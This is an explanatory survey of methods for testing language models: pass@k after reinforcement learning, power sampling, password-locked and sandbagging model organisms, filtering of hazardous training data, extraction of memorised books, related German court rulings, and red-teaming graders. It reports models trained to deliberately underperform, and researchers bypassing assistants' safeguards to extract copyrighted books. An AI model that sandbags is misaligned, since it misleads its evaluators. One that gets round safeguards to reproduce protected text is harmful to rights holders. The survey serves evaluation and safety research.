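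One exception is the easier test MATH500, where the GRPO model was still slightly ahead at 256 attempts, by 97.2% to 96.2%. Yue and colleagues also checked by hand whether the base model's rare successes were lucky guesses. Among the hardest school maths problems it had solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On AIME the figure was 5 of 6, but that is too few problems to support a firm conclusion.

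*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later examined 29 school maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before reinforcement learning and correctly after it. The base model solved each one within 64 samples, and about a quarter of its individual attempts were correct, so greedy decoding had understated what it could do.

### Getting more from a base model without training

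If reinforcement learning only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) using "power sampling", which makes likely answers much more likely by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power (the fourth, in their main experiments) and sampling in proportion to the result.

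Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first start leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of the two starts, 0.4 and 0.6, so the model picks the first only 31% of the time. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the whole answers instead. This gives 0.16 for the first start and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so the model picks the first 57% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a start that leads to one likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

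Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It repeats this many times as the answer grows, generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including a version that Karan and Du trained with GRPO on maths problems.

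| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

On maths, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from GRPO. But lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%, which means much of the apparent benefit of training came from sampling the base model at a poor setting. Power sampling did better than GRPO on programming, though the GRPO model had been trained only on maths. *Power-SMC (2026)* later reached comparable accuracy with a version of power sampling that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

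The result didn't hold on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested power sampling with Qwen3-4B-Base. Power sampling solved 9.6% of problems on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% for the model after reinforcement learning. Long answers seemed to cause trouble, since 22.4% of power-sampled responses on AIME never reached a final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling.

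Zhang, Lu and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, much as the Qwen team did in the earlier experiments. Replacing about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain on four years of AIME problems. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain. A base model's score can therefore depend substantially on one word that a tester may not think to try.

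### The case that training adds something

The most direct objection to Yue and colleagues is that some correct answers may be lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but when an attempt counted as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024.

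But there was little difference on two easier maths tests, and the trained model did no better on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. Another model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning because there was far too much of it for people to check. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some difficult cases by hand, but their result still depends on a small model's ability to find mistakes in competition maths.

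Controlled experiments suggest that both sides may be right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They wrote all the training data, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on longer problems too, including ones with 15 to 20 operations that the base model almost never solved.

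Training on problems that are far too hard fails because GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. If every answer is wrong, none is better than average and there is nothing to reinforce. To avoid this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled each problem 256 times to find the limits of what a model could solve. They then trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit before continuing with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Using a teacher's solutions makes this weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, since Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions can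 extend what a model solves.

A test can miss the rare successes that reinforcement learning needs as a starting point. In Qu's experiment, three models had learned two string operations separately, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, two still solved none, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, solved 48% with a single attempt at each. Qu checked its training logs and found that it could already combine the operations very rarely before reinforcement learning, solving 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once.

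A base model's pass@k at large k is a good guide to what training can make reliable, but not an upper limit. The experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and far less training than commercial models get, so they can't show how much reinforcement learning adds to the strongest models.

### Models trained to withhold an ability

A failed test is more convincing if the same methods have succeeded on a model known to have the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues created such models by "password-locking" them, which meant training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model imitated the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

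Ordinary prompting didn't recover the locked model's hidden performance. Every multiple-choice prompt included a correctly solved example, but the model had learned to answer badly anyway. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) worked much better. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer carries so little information.

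Fine-tuning is unlikely to have taught the model to program here, since one worked solution can't do that. If it had, it would be a poor test of what the model could already do. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password. When they had no good solutions to train on but could recognise one, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the model's initial attempts were good enough. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's solutions recovered only part of it, which could be a problem when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of anyone available to write demonstrations.

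Later work has made the locks harder to open. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, in 48 models with four kinds of lock. Some models are instructed to answer badly, some are password-locked, and some learned through reinforcement learning to withhold answers. For the fourth kind, the researchers retrained a password-locked model so that its internal activations, as well as its answers, changed when the password was missing.

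Results from such models are easiest to compare as the share of lost performance that a method recovers. Suppose a model scores 60% with its password and 25% without it. A method that raises the score without the password to 50% recovers 25 of the missing 35 points, or 71%.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a method based on a model's activations can do as well as fine-tuning at eliciting capabilities the model withholds. The method compares activations in about 40 pairs of honest and withholding runs and uses the honest ones as a reference. Its robustness reached its limit with models retrained to change their activations. For password-locked models, the honest runs come from using the password, which a real tester wouldn't have.

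*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that a tester who knows the password doesn't need elicitation. It therefore uses a prefill to produce a stand-in for the honest runs. The prefill partly recovered the hidden ability without examples or training, so changing the text to be continued can recover more of it than asking for a better answer, but less than fine-tuning often does.

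In all these experiments, the researchers locked the models' abilities themselves. A method that opens such locks might still fail on a model whose abilities became hidden in some other way. A tester who reports that a model lacks an ability should at least say which locks the same methods have opened.

### Testing whether filtering removed hazardous knowledge

Evidence that an ability is missing is especially useful to developers of open-weight models, because anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are published, so a refusal learned in post-training offers little protection. One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the pretraining text so that the model never learns it.

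O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They trained some on text with documents about hazardous biology filtered out, and another on the unfiltered text for comparison. They then asked all the models harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

Because multiple-choice options can give away the answer, O'Brien and colleagues also used completion-style questions, which leave the options out of the prompt and score the full text of each answer.

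The filtered models scored close to chance, most likely because they lacked the knowledge being tested. The model trained on unfiltered text did much better on the same questions, so the questions were probably sound. The filtered models also did about as well as that model on unrelated subjects, so they probably weren't broken.

Because a failed test might only mean poor elicitation, O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, could often recover a hidden ability with a single example. This difference suggests that filtering had prevented the models from learning the material, not just from showing it. The filtered models could still use the missing facts if a prompt or a search tool supplied them in the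 prefix.

### Checkpoints, open weights and agents

Developers now test their leading models mostly as agents on long tasks. Base models are poorly suited to such tasks, and sampling 256 attempts at one that takes hours is very expensive. Continuation tests are still useful during training and for models that anyone can download. Qu uses pass@64 to predict which checkpoints will benefit from reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues use pass@256 to choose the next training problems.

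Pass@k also has to account for tool use when it is applied to agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. The agent has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality, so an agent limited to one search can't find the answer by searching, no matter how many attempts it gets. They therefore limit both the number of attempts, k, and the number of rounds in which the agent can use its tools, T.

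Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning to answer questions using a search tool, then gave it 64 attempts of up to five rounds each. On 100 questions that needed one search after another, the number it could solve rose from 77 before training to 81 after. They take this as proof that reinforcement learning can expand what agents are able to do. But the model gained only five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. On maths problems, which the training didn't cover and the model attempted without the search tool, it gained three and lost three.

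The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions solved only 73 of the 100. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model failed, and failed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

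## Testing for memorised text

A language model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce it word for word from its weights. This matters when the passage is private or under copyright. It also matters when measuring a model's ability, because the model can pass a test by recalling the answers.

The standard method is prefix-suffix extraction. The tester takes a passage that may have been in the training text, splits it in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix) and checks whether the model continues with the second (the suffix). Many studies use 50 tokens (about 38 words) for each part. The method works best on base models, since a chat model tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

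### One attempt or a probability

The simplest version of the test makes one attempt with greedy decoding and counts the passage as memorised if the output matches the whole suffix. This can understate or overstate how likely the model is to produce the passage when sampling. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 suffix tokens a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining token 0.45 and a synonym 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the synonym and the test fails, even though more than a quarter of samples would contain the exact suffix. If every correct token instead has a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding succeeds because each one is the most likely choice, but sampling would produce the suffix only about once in 120 billion attempts.

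In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead scored the suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The product is the extraction probability, p, the share of samples that would reproduce the suffix exactly. For a quote from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 30B had an extraction probability of 35.2%, so a user who supplied the prefix would need about three attempts on average to get the quote.

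A long suffix can have a low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 such tokens, it is 0.0027%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 tries. A 50-token suffix reaches that threshold if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 87.1%.

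Ordinary text falls far below this because writers keep making choices that a model can't predict. If a model gives 45 of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.95 each, and the other five, which are names or unexpected words, 0.05 each, the suffix has a probability of about 1 in 32 million. Most prose has more than five such unexpected tokens in 50. Cooper and colleagues checked this with *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotes, the most likely of about 62,000 passages had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion, even with long prefixes.

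### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random, and the other 100 included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

For each book, the researchers took a window of 100 tokens and calculated the model's probability of producing the second half given the first. They then moved the window forward by 10 characters and repeated this to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gives about 27,000 windows, which overlap because the result can depend on where a passage is split. Finally, they calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall inside at least one second half with a probability above a chosen threshold.

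Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised the most, had coverage below 2% for most of them, and only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3 passed the 0.1% threshold. But there were some extreme exceptions. The table compares coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had trained on both books.

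| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

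Popularity probably explains much of the difference between the books, since excerpts from famous novels also appear all over the web. The developer's choices matter too. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% and 5.8% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Even when coverage is high, a user couldn't necessarily get the book out of the model. The user would need half the book to supply the prefixes, might need 1,000 tries for each suffix, and couldn't tell which try was right. So the researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B could write all of *Harry Potter* from the first six tokens of its opening line. They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several candidate continuations at once (here eight) and keeps the most likely overall. The program generated 50 tokens at a time and dropped the oldest text, so the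 prefix soon consisted almost entirely of the model's own output.

The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is identical. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and italics. The model tended to end the text after each chapter, so the researchers' code helped by inserting the next chapter's heading. They describe the case as extreme and unrepresentative of most other books they tested.

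### Famous quotes and other false leads

A memorised passage doesn't prove that the model trained on the book containing it. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Four small areas of the book passed the threshold. They contained famous quotes, including lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably memorised from other sources. To show that a model trained on a particular book, a tester needs passages that appear nowhere else.

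The prefix can also reveal the suffix. If the prefix includes a song's chorus, a model can copy the chorus when it repeats in the suffix, without having memorised the song. The tester should therefore split the lyrics before the first chorus.

Tests with short prefixes can miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Coverage of *Great Big Beautiful Life* stayed at zero with every prefix length, apart from its copyright notice, which suggests that the longer prefixes didn't simply make *Beloved* easier to guess. Low coverage with short prefixes is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a book.

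### Books from deployed assistants

Companies train their assistants to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and some also filter the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in August and September 2025 of whether four such assistants would still reproduce books. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying more of its text. They bypassed safeguards to get Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to start, and worked around a filter that interrupted Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok 3 mostly complied without such steps.

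The researchers had no log-probabilities, so they had to compare the output with the book. Requiring an exact match would be too strict for a text of 80,000 words, where one changed comma would mean failure. Counting every shared phrase would be too lenient. They therefore looked for long passages that matched almost word for word:

1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output.
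2. Join runs separated by no more than two words, then discard any shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to 10 words, then discard any shorter than 100 words.
4. Divide the number of matching words by the number of words in the book.

The result, called near-verbatim recall, gives no credit for paraphrase. For example, when GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it used the right characters and much the same events but scored zero. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

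| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they had memorised. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and it may have memorised later chapters too. Its 4% is still about 3,200 words.

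*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Recall was 10% or less in most of the experiments on copyrighted books, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue its opening. Newer models have since replaced all four, and these figures don't measure how much text the new ones would reproduce.

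### Whether the text before the prefix matters

Many products look up documents and put them in front of the user's text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model relies less on its memory when it has a document to work from. They used 50,000 random web passages and three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the same 32-token suffix three times: with the prefix alone, with a closely related document before the prefix, and with an unrelated document before it.

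The largest group of memorised passages stayed above the threshold in all three conditions. Adding a document pushed some passages below it and, less often, pushed others above it. Nearly all of the passages that crossed were already close to the threshold. The document had less effect as the prefix grew from 32 to 128 tokens, presumably because a longer prefix identifies the passage more clearly.

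Looking up documents may therefore reduce the total amount of text a model reveals, but the most strongly memorised passages remain. A test with bare prefixes misses passages that become extractable only when a document precedes them. However, the threshold in this study was a log-probability of −16, or about 1 in 9 million, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the books. Many of the passages that Satvaty and colleagues count as exposed would hardly ever appear in a product's output. To measure practical risk, a tester should score each passage after the kind of text the product puts before it, and use a threshold that reflects how many requests the product gets.

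### Finding test questions in the training text

Extraction can also reveal whether a model was trained on a benchmark. The tester cuts each question off partway and checks whether the model finishes it in the original words. A model can't work out the rest of a maths question just by being good at maths.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of maths problems and used greedy decoding to continue them. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B finished the question exactly, including a condition about powers of 2, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question. The table shows the share of problems that each model completed word for word from the first 60%. The two problem sets in the bottom rows were released after the models.

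| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The drop from 54.6% of 500 problems to none of 100 is too large to be chance, although the AIME sets have only 30 problems each. The Qwen models' training data almost certainly included many of the older problems.

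The result depends on how much of the question the tester shows. Given the first 80% of each problem, Llama 3.1 8B completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly, although it couldn't have seen them in training. Competition problems often end with stock phrases, so a short remainder can be easy to guess. Testers can measure how often this happens by running the same test on problems the model can't have seen.

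Wu and colleagues also tested how often models gave the right final answer when shown only part of a question. Given 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because this Llama model got only 1.6% right with the full questions. Its instruction-tuned version got 43.6% right with the full questions and 15.0% with 60% of each. Either some answers can be guessed from part of the question or Llama had seen some of the problems too, so completing a problem's wording is better evidence of memorisation than answering it correctly.

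Post-training can hide signs that a model has memorised text. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, but the post-trained Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4%. On AMC, the rate fell from 48.2% to zero. A tester with access only to the post-trained version might have concluded that the model had never seen the problems.

### What contamination did to claimed gains

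These results bear on a puzzling finding in reinforcement learning. Several studies had found that Qwen's maths scores rose even when training rewarded answers at random or rewarded wrong ones, but the same training did little for Llama. Wu and colleagues reproduced this on MATH-500 and looked for an explanation.

Part of the apparent gain from training came from the chat template. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the template and 72.2% without it. Training that only taught the model to cope with the template could therefore raise its score by more than 20 points without improving its mathematical ability.

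To test whether memory explained the rest, the researchers generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined its performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that bad rewards had worked on MATH-500 mainly by helping the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

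There is strong evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500, but less direct evidence that this caused the gains. The new problems also differed from MATH-500 in other ways, since they were long calculations with decimal answers and the model got partial credit for coming close. Unseen problems in the style of MATH-500 would have made a fairer comparison. Reinforcement learning still helped on the new problems when the rewards were correct.

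Memorisation may also explain part of the 25-point gain that Karan and Du got from power sampling with the same model and problems. Power sampling favours texts to which the model assigns a very high probability, and a memorised solution is such a text.

The tester whose model fixed 41% of 300 faulty programs can check that score in the same way. Suppose the model can complete 90 of the programs word for word from their first 60%. It fixes 60 of those 90, but only 63 of the other 210, or 30%. The 30% is a safer estimate of its ability, though the 90 programs might also be easier. Even 30% could be too high, because a model can learn from a solution without memorising the exact text. Testing on newly written programs would avoid both problems.

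### Extraction as evidence in court

On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court I treated memorisation as copyright infringement when it ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against two OpenAI companies. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of lyrics by nine well-known songwriters in response to simple requests. Klos's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (2025) reports that nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. The main question was therefore whether the models had memorised them.

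The Munich Regional Court found that both the lyrics stored in OpenAI's model and the lyrics in its output were reproductions under copyright law. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception only to preparing the training data, not to training the model itself. The court also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output, partly because such simple prompts had produced it. It rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

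The ruling isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported that the Regional Court had also ruled for GEMA against the AI music company Suno. That ruling wasn't final either. The judges in the Suno case heard about extraction research and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work imperfectly but still contains it. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this view contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

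American courts had less evidence of this kind to consider. Ahmed and colleagues describe two rulings that found training could be fair use, with limits. Both judges noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could produce copies of their books.

Cooper and colleagues argue that their results could help either side in a copyright case. If a model contains nearly all of a novel, a court might treat the model itself as a copy, and every download of the weights could be an infringement. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work. But authors who sue as a group have to show a common injury, and memorisation varies greatly from book to book. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4% in every model.

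The effort needed to extract a text may also affect who is responsible. The case against a developer is stronger if a simple request produces the text than if someone had to run thousands of prompts to get it. An expert who presents an extraction test in court should therefore state how many attempts it took, what settings they used and how much of the text they included in the prompt.

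## Red-teaming with text openings

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, so that developers can measure and fix the problem. The simplest way to red-team a text continuer is to give it the openings of many texts and count how often it continues them harmfully.

### From openings to a rate

The tester first defines the harm precisely enough that two people would usually label a text the same way. The tester then collects openings from real documents, writes them, or has a model generate them. Some testers also replay real conversations or supply the first words of the model's reply. The model continues each opening several times, and a grader labels each continuation.

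A program usually grades most of the continuations, so people need to check a sample of what it passes as well as what it flags. Suppose a model continues 200 openings 25 times each, and the grader flags 150 of the 5,000 continuations. People read all 150 and find that 90 are harmful. They also read 500 of the 4,850 that the grader passed and find 2 more, which suggests that it missed about 19 in all. The estimate is 109 harmful continuations, or 2.2%, instead of the grader's 3.0%.

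That estimate is still rough. With 2 cases in 500, the grader could plausibly have missed anywhere from 2 to 70 cases, so the rate could be between 1.8% and 3.2%. The choice of openings also adds uncertainty. To include it, the tester can draw 200 openings at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. Doing this many times shows how much the rate varies.

### RealToxicityPrompts

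Many later tests follow the design of *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and cut each in half to make an opening of about 12 tokens. They graded text with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The service scores text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of that scale.

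Each model wrote 25 continuations of every opening, each up to 20 tokens long. The researchers reported the worst score for each opening, averaged over all openings, and the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. In the table, CTRL-Wiki is the CTRL model with a control token that makes it write like Wikipedia.

| Model | Average worst score, toxic openings | Average worst score, other openings | At least one toxic result, toxic openings | At least one toxic result, other openings |
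|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 88% | 48% |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 87% | 50% |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 82% | 44% |

Half of the harmless openings led GPT-3 to write something toxic at least once in 25 tries. If every opening carried the same risk, a rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce this result. Real openings differ in risk, so the average rate must have been higher, but it could still be far below 50%. Both measures also rise with the number of continuations, so a test that draws 5 per opening isn't comparable with one that draws 25.

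The models followed the tone of the opening more than people did. In the original sentences, a toxic first half made a toxic second half slightly less likely. *GLaM* (2021), which gave Google's GLaM models the same openings, found that the toxicity of a continuation closely followed that of its opening. Part of the difference comes from how Gehman and colleagues selected the sentences, but a text continuer should follow the tone of its opening, since an angry opening is evidence of an angry author.

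### What was wrong with the grader

Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them. That may be accurate enough for comparing models that are often toxic, but the errors become a serious problem as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 160 correctly and 24 wrongly. If only 10 are toxic, it flags 8 correctly and about 30 wrongly, so most of the texts it flags are harmless.

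In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that after they had applied strong measures against toxicity, people judged most of the continuations with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.75 to be harmless. Mentions of identity were a common cause of these misleadingly high scores. For the model with the most heavily filtered training text, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

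Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without always telling users. When Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored saved outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the share of toxic outputs, even though its outputs hadn't changed.

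The grader's mistakes could also go unnoticed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that developers had used it both to filter training text and to grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly removes a dialect from the training text, grading the model with Perspective can't reveal the loss. Perspective also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

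Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Researchers were still using Perspective in 2026, for example to test GPT-2 in the replication study *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can still compare new graders with it. They found no available replacement with both fixed versions and a clearly stated definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name.

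### Newer graders and their errors

Most red-teaming now covers a wider range of harms. The grader is either a classifier trained for safety or a general language model given written instructions. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce output the grader labels harmful.

That rate depends heavily on the grader. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight graders the same 1,040 replies that two Llama models produced under an automated attack. One of the researchers labelled the replies by hand and found 48 harmful ones, or 4.6%. The table compares four of the graders with those labels.

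| Grader | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is only one percentage point above the human rate, but human labelers judged just 13 of the 58 replies it flagged to be harmful. It judged each reply without the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs, and has no category for misinformation. It also rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable than Llama 2 (7.7% to 3.5%), while the HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable (4.4% to 1.9%). The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

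Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. A model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke has complied, but it is unlikely to mislead anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. A single person's labels aren't definitive either, but the criterion behind them was written down before the labelling began.

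In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people checked 6,642 replies that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful and found that only 22% were. Four other graders did little better than chance at telling the harmful replies from the rest. These results apply only to replies that a grader had already flagged, which are the hard cases. On 100 randomly chosen runs of an AI agent, the grader in *SIRAJ* (2025) matched human labels 94% of the time. Both results can be right because most replies are easy to grade. All eight of Wan and colleagues' graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 replies.

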